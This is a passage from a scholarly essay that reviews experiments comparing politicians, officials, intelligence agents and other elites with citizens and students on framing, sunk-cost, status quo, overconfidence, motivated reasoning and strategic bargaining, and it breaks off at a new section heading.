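The clearest evidence that experience can make a bias worse comes from intelligence agents, whose job is to assess risks. *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (Reyna, Chick and colleagues, 2013) compared agents, college students and adults who had left college on 30 risky choices in gain and loss frames. The agents had larger framing biases than the students and were also more confident in their decisions.

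They had expected this result because of fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store both the verbatim details of information, such as the exact numbers in the disease problem, and its gist, or general meaning. Corbin, Reyna and colleagues (2015) argue in *How Reasoning, Judgment, and Decision Making are Colored by Gist-based Intuition* that people rely more on gist as they gain experience and expertise, and that many biases should therefore grow with experience.

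The disease problem shows how reading for the gist could produce a framing effect. In the gain frame, the gist is that some people live under program A and perhaps nobody does under program B, so A looks better. In the loss frame, the gist is that some people die under A and perhaps nobody does under B, so B looks better. A student who multiplies 600 by one-third will notice that the programs save the same number of people on average. An experienced official who reads for the gist may skip the arithmetic and choose the program that looks better in the frame presented.

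Relying on gist is useful in most work because officials can't remember every number in every file and usually don't need to. The disease problem is designed so that the gist misleads, so the agents' result doesn't show that they judge threats badly in general. It is also unclear whether experience caused the bias, because agents differ from students in age and in how they were selected, and may have favored intuition before they were recruited. Testing the same people at the start of their careers and again ten years later would help separate these explanations.

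This is still a serious problem for the elite objection. If fuzzy-trace theory is right, practice can make a person both better at the job and more sensitive to how a briefing paper describes the options.

### The pull of the status quo

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the existing one. An employee shows this bias if she stays in the pension plan her company enrolled her in, even though she would have picked another from a list. The bias matters in politics because every proposal competes with the policy already in place.

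Sheffer and colleagues tested whether people's choice between two economic plans depends on which one is described as the status quo. The first plan had 3 percent growth and a 3 percent budget deficit, and the second had 5 percent growth and a 5 percent deficit. Some participants read that the first plan was the status quo, and others read that the second was. A person who prefers the first plan for its smaller deficit should choose it either way.

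Sixty-nine percent of the politicians chose the 3 percent plan when it was the status quo, but only 34 percent chose it when the 5 percent plan was. The status quo label therefore shifted support for the same plan by 35 points. Among citizens, support shifted by 28 points, from 68 to 40 percent. The samples, 377 politicians and 4,375 citizens, were larger than in the disease problem.

Both groups favored whichever plan was already in place. Sheffer and colleagues also concluded that politicians adhere to the status quo more than citizens do, but the evidence for this is weaker. With this many politicians, the shift has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is larger than the 7-point difference between the groups. Nearly all of that difference came from Canada, where 76 percent of politicians and 60 percent of citizens chose the status quo. In Belgium, the two groups' choices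 were almost identical.

Ideology doesn't explain the result either. In the same interviews, Sheffer and colleagues asked the politicians about the government's role in the economy. Opponents of intervention kept the status quo 70 percent of the time and supporters 66 percent, which was not a significant difference. But a preference for existing policy is not always a mistake. Change has drawbacks that a short description leaves out, and legislators may know more about them than citizens do.

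### Sunk costs and the loan program

A clean test of the sunk-cost effect varies only the amount already spent. Suppose a project needs another $10 million and will then be worth $8 million. A researcher tells half the participants that the government has already spent $5 million on it, and the other half that it has spent $50 million. Nobody in either group should approve the extra money. If more people approve it after hearing the larger figure, past spending has influenced their choice.

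Participants in the three parliaments instead read that five years earlier the government had put $500 million into a loan program for small businesses, expecting to get all of it back. The program had fallen short by $50 million in one version and $200 million in the other. The department in charge wanted another $100 million for one more year, and its officials projected that this would recover the whole shortfall and the new $100 million. Participants then voted for or against the proposal.

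Overall, 84 percent of politicians voted to extend the program, compared with 71 percent of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues took this as evidence that politicians are more prone to escalate their commitment. The article originally appeared with the wrong image for this experiment, and they later published the correct one, which covers 382 politicians and 4,415 citizens.

That interpretation is doubtful, because a larger sunk cost did not make either group more likely to continue. Among politicians, support was 86 percent when the program had fallen short by $50 million and 81 percent when it had fallen short by $200 million. Among citizens, it fell from 72 to 70 percent. Neither decline was statistically significant, but a sunk-cost effect should have raised support.

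Also, anyone who believes the officials' projection in the vignette should vote for the program, whatever the government has already spent, because the government would pay $100 million and get back $150 million in the first version or $300 million in the second. The larger shortfall makes the deal look more profitable, but it also gives people more reason to doubt the department's forecasts. These two influences and any real sunk-cost effect may have canceled each other out.

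The 13-point gap between politicians and citizens could therefore come from attitudes. Legislators might trust a department's figures more than citizens do, or might like loan programs for small businesses. Sheffer and colleagues found that 87 percent of the politicians who favored government intervention supported the extension, compared with 81 percent of those who opposed intervention. Both groups supported it well above the citizens' rate of 71 percent, so opinions about intervention can't explain the whole gap. Age and sex don't explain it either, because politicians were still more supportive than citizens of similar age and the same sex. Trust in officials' projections remains a possible explanation.

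Unelected officials have shown the bias too. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) reported framing and sunk-cost effects among staff of the World Bank and the British government's aid department, whose work is supposed to be based on evidence.

### Status, power and a losing investment

Renshon (2015), in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, used real money to study escalation of commitment. His participants were political and military leaders attending an executive program at the Harvard Kennedy School, along with people from the Boston area who matched them demographically. They played the "Island Game", a series of choices set in a story of war and peace. At each step they could put more money into a losing cause or stop.

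Renshon tested whether fear of losing status makes people escalate. Before the game, he gave some participants reason to feel that their status was under threat. They invested more in the losing cause on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among participants with little power, those who felt threatened wasted considerably more money. The threat had no significant effect on participants with more power.

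Renshon measured power both by people's actual authority and by how powerful they felt, with similar results. In the terms of Kertzer's equation, power changed the treatment effect, which is the kind of difference the elite objection depends on. Renshon also cites psychological research in which powerful people were less affected by loss aversion.

This gives the objection only limited support. The powerful participants resisted a status threat, but they may still have had a sunk-cost bias to begin with. Renshon could not assign power at random, so what protected them might be a trait that had helped them rise, such as calmness under pressure. The difference also comes from comparing subgroups after a weak overall result, and subgroup findings often fail to replicate. A book chapter with the same title pairs the game with a hypothetical investment decision in the style of older sunk-cost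 experiments.

### Patience before an election

The last task in the three parliaments concerned time discounting, the tendency to value a benefit less the longer one waits for it. Participants could have a community center in six months with a guaranteed $10 million, or wait two years for a larger sum. Sheffer and colleagues raised the larger sum from $11 million to $25 million and recorded the first amount for which each person agreed to wait.

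The average was $14.3 million for politicians and $14.6 million for citizens. Over an eighteen-month delay, these amounts correspond to annual returns of about 27 and 29 percent. Both figures are somewhat too high, because a person who turned down $12 million and accepted $14 million might have accepted $13 million if the list had included it.

Impatience is a trait and not a bias in itself, so these averages are weak evidence about rationality. The more relevant treatment was the mention of an upcoming election, which might tempt politicians to prefer quick results. They asked for slightly more money to wait with the election mentioned than without it ($14.7 million against $14.0 million), but the difference was not significant. The increase was larger among politicians in safe seats, who had less to fear from an election, but this difference was not significant either.

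Politicians also answered more consistently than citizens in the same task. The main analysis excluded participants whose answers across the list were inconsistent, such as those who would wait for $14 million but not for $17 million. This removed 89 of 300 politicians (30 percent) and 1,545 of 3,083 citizens (50 percent). Politicians may be more careful decision makers in this respect, but they were interviewed, while the citizens filled in an online survey, where it is easier to click through a list without reading it.

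### Why the results conflict

Vis and Stolwijk name Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) as an example of research that found mostly differences between elites and other people. The 2006 study compared military officers with students, and is the main study behind the claim that student samples mislead. But officers know what military options can achieve and may have different views about when to use them, so they could decide differently from students without being more or less biased.

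Small samples account for some of the other disagreements. The table below gives the results for each of the three parliaments, using figures from Sheffer and colleagues. Each cell shows the figure for politicians first, then the figure for citizens.

| Measure | Belgium | Canada | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect (points) | 42 / 42 | 45 / 35 | 16 / 27 |
| Voted to extend the loan program (%) | 85 / 69 | 75 / 60 | 90 / 84 |
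| Chose the status quo plan (%) | 64 / 65 | 76 / 60 | 67 / 64 |
| Sum needed to wait ($ million) | 14.0 / 14.0 | 13.8 / 14.9 | 16.6 / 15.8 |

On the disease problem, politicians in Israel showed no significant framing effect, while those in Belgium showed the same effect as citizens, so a study run only in Israel would have reached a different conclusion from one run only in Belgium. But the Israeli result rests on 29 politicians, and its margin of error is so wide that the true effect there could easily match Belgium's.

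The Belgian sample is also the most representative. In the first round, 85 of the 100 legislators in the Flemish group took part, and in the second round about two-thirds of the members of three Belgian parliaments did. The Canadian sample was skewed toward New Democrats, who held a third of the seats in the House of Commons but made up 59 percent of the federal legislators in the second round. Conservatives held more than half the seats but made up 22 percent. The Canadian gap on the status quo may therefore reflect who agreed to an interview more than how politicians in general decide. In Belgium, politicians and citizens matched closely on every task except the loan program, whose results are the hardest to interpret.

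In this study, the gambling rate rose by 39 points among politicians in the three parliaments, compared with 17 points among municipal politicians in the Dutch study. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference. The comparison groups behaved alike, with rises of 35 points among the citizens and 33 points among the Dutch students. The Dutch politicians held local office, but they also faced a different task, choosing between amounts rather than making a policy decision about an epidemic.

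The setting may matter more than the level of office. Vis and Stolwijk also asked their participants to propose a budget for dealing with troublemakers in a municipality. Some read that there were 23 troublemakers and others that there were 53. The students set a larger budget for the larger group, but the politicians did not, even though both students and politicians agreed when asked that the budget should depend on the number. This error, called scope neglect, was worse among the people with experience of municipal budgets.

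Vis and Stolwijk suggest that the task was routine for politicians, who could answer quickly from habit, while the students had to think it through. This explanation resembles Reyna's account of the intelligence agents. It would also explain why politicians did better than students on abstract lotteries but no better than citizens on the disease problem. If it is correct, studies that use abstract lotteries underestimate how biased politicians are in their own field.

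But the pattern has exceptions. The politicians in *How politicians make decisions under risk* faced political choices and still chose more rationally than students. Vis and Stolwijk also found no direct effects of familiarity. Politicians with longer service responded to the treatments no differently from newcomers, and spokespersons on public order did no better or worse on the nuisance problem than their colleagues. Many participants left the question about length of service blank, so the test of that factor was weak.

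The remaining difference between the studies is in their stakes. Legislators in the three parliaments voted on imaginary programs, whereas the Dutch members of parliament and Renshon's leaders made some of their choices for money. The paid studies give a more favorable picture of elites, which fits the rationalist argument that people think harder when a decision has consequences. However, the paid and unpaid tasks also involved different problems. Linde and Vis used money for their lotteries and hypothetical scenarios for their political decisions, so a difference between the two could come from either the payment or the subject. Separating these effects would require giving politicians the same problem and paying only half of them for their answers.

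## Overconfidence and motivated reasoning in experts and officials

In the disease problem, the researcher tells participants that program B has a one-third chance of saving everyone. Leaders deciding on war have to estimate their chances of winning themselves, and if both sides overestimate, the bargaining range can close even though each chooses sensibly given its estimate. Tests of framing and sunk costs can't detect this error, because it concerns what people believe rather than how they choose. Studies of officials and political experts have found many such errors, but only some compare these groups with the public.

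### Scoring probability estimates

A general who gives an attack a 70 percent chance of success and then loses may have judged badly or had bad luck. To tell which, a researcher has to collect many estimates and check their calibration. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) contains the largest public collection of such estimates from security officials. Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four military education programs. Nearly three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. More than 90 percent of most cohorts took part, so the results don't depend on a few willing volunteers, as they do in many studies of elites.

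Each official estimated, for 30 to 40 statements, the chance that each was true. Most concerned facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

The table shows how often statements turned out to be true at four levels of stated probability. It also gives the figures Friedman reports for two other groups. One is people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who took the same survey as one of the official cohorts. The other is volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament.

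| Stated probability | True, officials | True, online sample | True, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | – | – |
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 90% | 57% | – | – |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

In a perfectly calibrated group, every figure would match the one in the first column. The officials were far too confident at both ends of the scale.

The Brier score measures a person's accuracy as the average squared difference between their probability estimates and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 75 percent to a true statement scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 on that statement, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25.

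The 90 percent row shows how heavily this measure penalizes overconfidence. The true statements (57 percent) scored 0.01 each and the false ones (43 percent) scored 0.81 each, for an average of 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.35. Answering "50 percent" to all of these statements would have scored 0.25.

The same was true of the survey as a whole, in which the average official scored 0.280 and 68 percent did worse than 0.25. The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their excess certainty canceled out its benefit to their scores. Friedman calculated that 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgment. Even when officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

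### Officials against the public

Friedman notes that the officials were significantly more overconfident than the Good Judgment forecasters. That comparison is weak evidence about elites, because the two groups answered different questions, and people tend to be more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. The forecasters could also look things up and revise their estimates.

The comparison with the online sample is better because both groups took the same survey. The two groups were about equally overconfident, but Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) report in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that officials assessed probabilities substantially better overall. There is a hint of this in the table. In the online sample, statements rated at 95 percent were true no more often than those rated at 80 percent, while among officials they were true slightly more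 often. Careers in national security seem to have increased the officials' knowledge without making them more aware of its limits.

A defender of the elite objection can reply that officials put less effort into a survey than into their work. Friedman accepts this and treats his results as a measure of intuition. The evidence from real intelligence work is mixed. He cites a study by Mandel and Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which were, if anything, too cautious. Miller's study of 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation found overconfidence at first and better judgment later. Neither study included a sample of the public, so they can't show whether the analysts were better than other people. But the Canadian result shows that overconfidence at work is not inevitable. Several people also usually review an intelligence report, which is a check that a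 minister forming a first impression of a crisis doesn't have.

### A tilt toward "yes"

The officials were more likely to believe false statements than to reject true ones, and Friedman tested whether the wording of his questions caused this. He asked some officials for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Both statements can't be true, so the average answers should add up to at most 100 percent. Across 280 questions of this kind, the sum averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent in 244 of them. One explanation is that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false.

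This result bears on the bargaining model because two hostile governments are in much the same position as the two groups of officials. Each government is estimating whether its own side will win. Suppose both have the same information, which points to even odds, and the tilt adds five points to each side's estimate of its own chances. A then puts its chance of winning at 55 percent, while B puts A's chance at 45. This ten-point gap eliminates the bargaining range only if the combined costs of war are below a tenth of the prize. On its own, the tilt is too small to explain most wars, though it would add to any other reason the two sides had for optimism.

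### Two minutes of training

Friedman also randomly chose some officials to read a short text before the survey. They read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly everyone would have scored better with less certainty, and they saw a chart of the errors. This took about two minutes. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 in the group that didn't read the text (lower scores are better).

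This result is encouraging for such a simple treatment, but even the trained officials did worse than someone who answers 50 percent to every question. Nearly all the improvement came from greater caution, so the training did not make them better at telling true statements from false ones. Each official took the survey only once, so the effect may have worn off by the following week.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser had earlier studied whether officials should use numbers to express probabilities. Intelligence agencies often prefer words like "likely", partly because they fear that numbers look more scientific than they are and will encourage rash decisions. The researchers gave officials and online respondents scenarios such as a hostage rescue, and expressed the chances in words for some participants and in percentages for others. The percentages did not encourage rash decisions. In one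 sample of 199 officials, average support for the rescue on a seven-point scale was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, and those who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for further information. In a second sample of 208 officials, who read three scenarios, numbers made no significant difference to support.

Using numbers did magnify overconfidence when participants had to produce the estimates themselves, especially among those who were worst at the task. This may be because an analyst who wants to leave room for doubt starts from 100 percent and comes down only to 95, while "very likely" covers anything from 80 percent up.

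Still, using words instead of numbers does not prevent overconfidence. In the 2025 study, statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. Vague language also discards information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into the broad categories of the verbal scales, which made the forecasts less accurate.

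### Experts who had years to think

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, draws on more than 80,000 forecasts collected between the 1980s and 2003 from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Some worked in government, but many were academics, journalists or think-tank analysts with no direct say over policy. For a typical question, the expert divided 100 percent probability among three possible futures, such as a country's defense spending staying within its recent range, rising above it or falling below it.

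Tetlock compared these forecasts with mechanical rules. One rule gave every outcome the same probability, which he likened to a chimpanzee throwing darts, and another assumed that recent trends would continue. The experts as a group did hardly better than the first rule and worse than the second. Specialists were no more accurate on their own subject than well-informed people from other fields. They did beat a group of undergraduates who worked from short briefings, so some knowledge improved accuracy, but the improvement seemed to stop long before a person became a specialist.

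How the experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than how much they knew. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and expect exceptions. Foxes were more accurate and better calibrated. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialty, perhaps because knowing more gave them more material for a confident story.

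Tetlock found that the experts whom journalists consulted most often were more overconfident than their less-known colleagues. He couldn't assign fame at random, so the cause is unclear. A confident manner may attract journalists, or their attention may make experts more confident. If a confident manner also appeals to voters and parties, it could help people reach office.

Experience did little to correct these experts because they could usually excuse their mistakes. Tetlock found that they took full credit for forecasts that came true and explained away the ones that failed, for example by saying the event had almost happened or would happen later.

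### Forecasters chosen for accuracy

The best evidence that people can overcome overconfidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It recruited more than 2,000 volunteers, who made nearly a million forecasts about international politics and received Brier scores for them. Most were moderately overconfident, as the table shows. But a small group of "superforecasters" with the best scores in one year also did well the next, which they would not have done if they had just been lucky. Participants randomly assigned to an hour of online training in avoiding cognitive biases also forecast significantly better than the rest.

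This supports part of the elite objection, because selection and practice did produce people with better judgment. However, the project selected people for accuracy and told them exactly how wrong they had been, whereas a politician can have a long and successful career without anyone scoring her forecasts. Officials in each of Friedman's cohorts told him that this kind of feedback was new to them, and American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting it because it could expose analysts to too much criticism. The superforecasters were also volunteers from the public, so their success is weak evidence of how well leaders judge.

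### Reading a table through one's politics

Tetlock's experts had good reason to defend their forecasts because their reputations depended on them. Motivated reasoning can distort how people read evidence even when much less is at stake. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 954 Danish city councillors and later on 1,006 members of the Danish public.

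In the main task, participants saw a small table of invented figures and had to say which of two schools performed better. One school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the other had 47 satisfied and 9 dissatisfied. The correct answer is the second school, because 84 percent of its parents were satisfied, compared with 77 percent at the first, even though the first had more satisfied parents in total. Some participants saw the schools labeled A and B, while others saw one labeled public and the other private. That distinction is sensitive in Denmark, where councils often argue about using private suppliers. A second version of the task used road maintenance instead of schools.

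With the neutral labels, 73 to 77 percent of councillors answered correctly, and their views on private suppliers made no significant difference. With the political labels, 84 to 98 percent answered correctly when the correct answer suited their views, but only 38 to 61 percent did so among those whose views it contradicted most.

The neutral labels make this unusually clean evidence. The councillors were asked only which school did better in the table, so their past experience of private schools had no bearing on the answer. In real life, a councillor who distrusts private schools may have good reasons to discount a favorable report about one. The experiment can't show whether the councillors wanted a particular answer or guessed from their general beliefs to avoid the arithmetic, but either habit would be dangerous in someone reading an intelligence report.

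The study also compares councillors directly with the public. Citizens showed the bias on schools but not on roads, while councillors showed it in three of the four tests across both subjects. The difference between the groups was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that councillors are more biased, and the samples were too small to show that the two groups are equally biased.

Baekgaard and colleagues then varied the amount of evidence, expecting more of it to weaken the bias by making the right answer harder to avoid. Participants compared a public and a private provider of medical rehabilitation using one, three or five rows of figures, which all favored the same provider. Among councillors, extra rows seemed to strengthen the bias instead. This finding is less secure than the evidence for the bias itself, because only the difference between one row and five was significant,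 and only when the private provider was the better one. Among citizens, the number of rows made no significant difference.

### Politicians who resist correction

Politicians and the public differ more clearly when researchers try to remove the bias. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan found that politicians resisted such attempts more than the public did. The researchers told some participants that they would have to justify their evaluations, a standard way of making people think more carefully. Politicians who were told this relied more on their political attitudes and less on the information. *Biased by Design?*, a summary of the research, describes politicians as more likely than voters to double down on their beliefs.

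This is a difference in decision-making, but it is the opposite of the one that would support the elite objection. One plausible explanation is that politicians routinely justify themselves as part of their job, usually to defend a position they have already taken. When asked for reasons, they may therefore prepare a defense where a citizen might check the figures.

Facts may still change politicians' minds. Dahlmann and Petersen, who worked on the Danish study of councillors, point out in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that few Danish politicians could stay credible for long while denying unambiguous evidence. They expect evidence to change minds slowly, through public pressure and repetition. That may be fast enough for climate policy, but a leader in a military crisis may have only a few days.

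### Expertise and other people's opinions

Expertise can also make officials quicker to dismiss people who disagree with them. In an experiment with 1,669 Swedish elected officials, researchers asked each official which of five policy areas they knew most and least about. The official later read an appeal from imaginary voters who held the opposite view to their own. The appeal concerned either the official's strongest area or their weakest, chosen at random.

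Officials judged the voters more harshly when the issue was in the officials' own strongest area. On a seven-point scale, they agreed less that the voters had based their opinion on facts (by 0.35 points) and that the voters understood the issue (by 0.28 points). Neither effect proves bias, because an expert on hospitals may be right that voters have misunderstood hospital policy. Officials were also a little less likely to believe that most voters shared the group's opinion. This is harder to justify by expertise, since someone can know about hospitals without knowing what voters want. However, this last effect was no longer clear once the researchers controlled for which of the five issues the official had read about.

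A second experiment tried to make officials feel like experts. Some of the 1,143 participants described a time when their expertise had been useful, and others described how they had become interested in politics. The first group expressed slightly fewer doubts about their own decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The exercise also did not make officials measurably more closed-minded. Neither experiment included ordinary citizens, so they don't show whether expertise affects politicians more than other people.

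### Misjudging the public

Foreign policy elites badly misjudge their own voters' opinions. In the paired surveys by Kertzer and colleagues, elites' estimates of public opinion were close to the truth on only one of 24 questions. Across the questions, their estimates barely correlated with actual public support (0.06), whereas studies of domestic issues have found correlations between 0.58 and 0.82.

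These surveys alone can't show that elites are worse than other people at judging public opinion, because guessing what strangers think is hard for everyone. An accompanying experiment on international organizations was a better test. Kertzer and colleagues asked 588 members of the foreign policy elite and 1,000 members of the public about sending American troops to drive out an invading army. Half of each group read that NATO supported the intervention and half that NATO opposed it. Participants gave their own opinion and then estimated how many Americans would support the mission.

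When NATO favored intervention, elites underestimated public support for it by 43 percentage points and the public underestimated it by 28. When NATO opposed intervention, the errors were 28 and 13 points. Elites did about 15 points worse in both cases, but NATO's backing also increased each group's error by 15 points, so both groups underestimated the effect of that backing equally. Elites made larger errors because they thought Americans were less willing to intervene in general. The people with the most education made the largest errors, and members of Congress and their staff did no better than people who never face voters.

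Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians estimated public opinion on domestic issues more accurately than the public did. Politicians may get more practice with these issues, since voters complain about schools and taxes far more often than about alliances.

The error does not obviously make war more likely, either. A president who underestimates public support for a war will overestimate how much it would hurt him politically, and in the bargaining model a leader who expects more harm from war settles for less. Kertzer and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that leaders may also misjudge their own government's resolve if it depends partly on the voters. Models of crisis bargaining usually assume that a government knows its own resolve but not its rival's.

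## Strategic reasoning and bargaining in elite samples

A leader in a crisis has to predict what rivals will do as well as how voters will react. The leader's best move depends on the rival's, and the rival is making the same calculation. Students rarely carry this reasoning as far as standard game theory assumes, but people who negotiate for a living might come closer. Two studies from the University of California, San Diego, tested this on American policy and business elites. The elites were more strategic and more patient than students, but they departed further from the theory than students did when dividing money.

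### The guessing game

Researchers often measure level-k reasoning with a guessing game. Each player names a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and should guess 33. If the others are likely to think of that too, the best guess is 22, which is two-thirds of 33. One more step gives 15. If everyone kept reasoning this way, they would all guess 0. This is the game's only equilibrium, the only outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own number.

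In the level-k model, level-0 players guess at random, level-1 players respond to level-0 players, and level-2 players respond to level-1 players. If players guess numbers from 0 to 100 and the winning number is M times the average guess, a level-k player guesses 50 × Mᵏ. Most people are at level 2 or below.

A player's score depends partly on how they expect their opponents to play. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues point out in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (2014) that even Henry Kissinger should have stopped after one step of reasoning if he thought everyone else was guessing at random. The game therefore measures how strategically people act, and they may be capable of more strategic reasoning than they show.

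To get a more reliable score, the researchers had each person play six versions of the game, with multipliers from 1/4 to 7/4. They classed someone as level 2 if at least four of the six guesses were closest to the level-2 answer, and they included anyone who reasoned further in the same category. The table shows results from the second study, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014), *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, which also tested people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The last three rows cover tasks described below.

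| Measure | Students | Online sample | Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 53% | 52% | 22% |
| Level 1 | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| Level 2 or higher | 7% | 3% | 18% |
| Patient choices, out of 20 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Average offer | $39 | $43 | $43 |
| Average minimum demand | $25 | $27 | $31 |

The elites were clearly more strategic than either comparison group, but over 80% of them still took at most one step of reasoning. Some of the gap may also come from beliefs about the other players, since elites knew they were playing elites and students knew they were playing students.

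Stopping early can be the better choice, because following the theory to the end works well only if the other players do so too. Suppose that everyone in the elite sample guessed what the model predicts for their level, with level-0 players averaging 50. With a multiplier of two-thirds, the average guess would be 35 and the winning number about 23. A level-2 player who guessed 22 would do very well, while a player who followed the theory all the way to 0 would do worse than a level-1 player who guessed 33.

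Hafner-Burton and colleagues concluded that theories of international relations are well supported when they assume that leaders take account of what others might do and avoid obviously bad moves, but less well supported when they assume that leaders can reason their way to an equilibrium. People who play the same game repeatedly may reach the equilibrium by learning, but few leaders face enough similar crises to learn this way.

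The difference matters for Fearon's account of private information, in which governments discount each other's claims because both have reason to exaggerate. In formal models, level-1 players are more easily influenced by cheap talk, meaning statements that don't directly affect either side's payoffs. A level-1 leader might therefore believe a sincere warning that a more sophisticated leader would dismiss. That could prevent a war, but the same leader would also be easier to bluff.

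### Patience with one's own money

Participants in both studies also made 20 choices between $100 in 30 days and a larger sum, ranging from $100.17 to $123.07, in 60 days. Someone who chose to wait in ten of the 20 cases, as the average elite participant did, would typically wait the extra month for $2.10. Someone who chose to wait in only six cases, slightly fewer than the average student, would typically require $8.68.

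This result seems to conflict with the study of three parliaments by Sheffer and colleagues, in which politicians and citizens were about equally patient. But those legislators were deciding when to spend public money on a community center, while these participants were deciding when to receive money themselves. Wealth may explain part of the gap, because people with high incomes have little reason to hurry for $100. LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues report in their *Supplementary Information Appendix* that 62 of the 92 elites who gave their income earned at least $200,000 a year.

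Patience matters to rationalists because, in many bargaining models, whether two states can settle depends on how much they value the future. An impatient state may prefer to take what it can get now rather than negotiate longer for a better result.

### Joining a treaty

The first study tested whether these traits affect a political decision. Its 92 elites included former members of Congress, trade negotiators, civil servants and senior executives, with an average of 21 years' experience. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts, and nearly 20 percent of those they approached took part. When they sent the same invitation to congressional staff who didn't know their laboratory, nobody responded.

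Participants read about a trade agreement and said how likely they would be to join it. In one version, an independent body promptly punished countries that broke the rules, while the other version had no formal means of punishing them. Joining was more valuable if other countries joined and complied, so a participant who thought strategically might notice that joining would encourage others to join.

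Among 509 students, enforcement raised the stated likelihood of joining by about 5 percentage points. Level-2 students were about 11 points more likely to join than level-0 students. They also mentioned more often in written comments how their decision might influence other countries, which fits the proposed explanation. Patience made no measurable difference to joining, though patient students were willing to invite more countries to the negotiations. The researchers could not assign strategic reasoning at random, so another characteristic of the level-2 students, such as general interest in international politics, might explain part of the difference in joining.

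Elites were about 10 points more willing than students to join the treaty without enforcement. Hafner-Burton and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in the effects of enforcement or the two traits. They concluded that elites have more of these traits, but that the traits influence elites' and students' decisions in much the same way.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The paper's estimates imply that enforcement raised elites' likelihood of joining by less than 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The true effect among elites could be zero, or larger than the effect among students. The paper says that enforcement significantly changed elites' views, but these figures don't support that claim. The comparison of level-2 reasoners is even less precise, since the elite sample probably included fewer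 than 20 of them.

More strategic people will not always be more cooperative. In this experiment, one country's participation made joining more attractive to others. Where each side gains by exploiting the other's cooperation, someone who thinks further ahead may be more reluctant to cooperate. In a later experiment on elites, *No False Promises* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, 2017) found that they became less willing to join an agreement as non-compliance became more likely. It also found tentative evidence that this prospect deterred patient elites more than others.

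### The ultimatum game

The second study used the ultimatum game, which is much closer to the bargaining model of war. A proposer offers a responder part of a fixed sum, in this case a $100 prize. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing.

If both players care only about the money from this one game, a responder should accept $1 rather than get nothing, and a proposer who foresees this should offer $1 and keep $99. In experiments around the world, however, proposers often offer an even split, and responders usually reject offers of less than a quarter of the money.

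LeVeck and colleagues had 102 elites and 132 students play the ultimatum game as both proposer and responder against anonymous members of their own group. Sixty-seven of the elites worked in government, 27 in business, and eight in think tanks or other organizations. As responders, they stated the lowest offer they would accept before learning the proposer's offer.

Whatever the offer, a responder who wants only money does at least as well with the lowest possible minimum. The proposer doesn't know the minimum, so raising it can't lead to a higher offer. If the offer is $30, a responder with a minimum of $25 gets $30 and one with a minimum of $35 gets nothing. If the offer is $40, both get $40.

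Elites set an average minimum of $31, compared with $25 for students and $27 for the online sample. Both differences were statistically significant. By the theory's standard, the experienced negotiators did worse than either comparison group.

The elites' offers are weaker evidence against the theory. Elites offered more than students but almost exactly the same as the online sample, so the gap may reflect something about students. A selfish proposer who understood the responders might also make a generous offer, because it can earn more. Suppose half of all responders insist on $40 and the rest will accept $1. Offering $40 guarantees the proposer $60, while offering $1 earns $99 half the time, or $49.50 on average.

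Elites' greater patience and strategic reasoning do not explain their higher demands. In the combined sample of elites and students, level-1 players demanded about $6 less than level-0 players, and level-2 players about $10 less. More patient players also demanded less. Both relationships had the same direction among elites alone but were not statistically significant. Based on these traits alone, elites should have demanded less than students. When the researchers held both traits constant, the gap between the groups grew from about $6.50 to $11.50.

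In the treaty study, Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggested that researchers who can't recruit elites could give more weight to students who are as patient and strategic as elites. In the ultimatum game, this would have moved the estimate further from elite behavior, because patient and strategic students demand even less than the average student, who already demands less than elites do.

### Why a career negotiator might refuse $20

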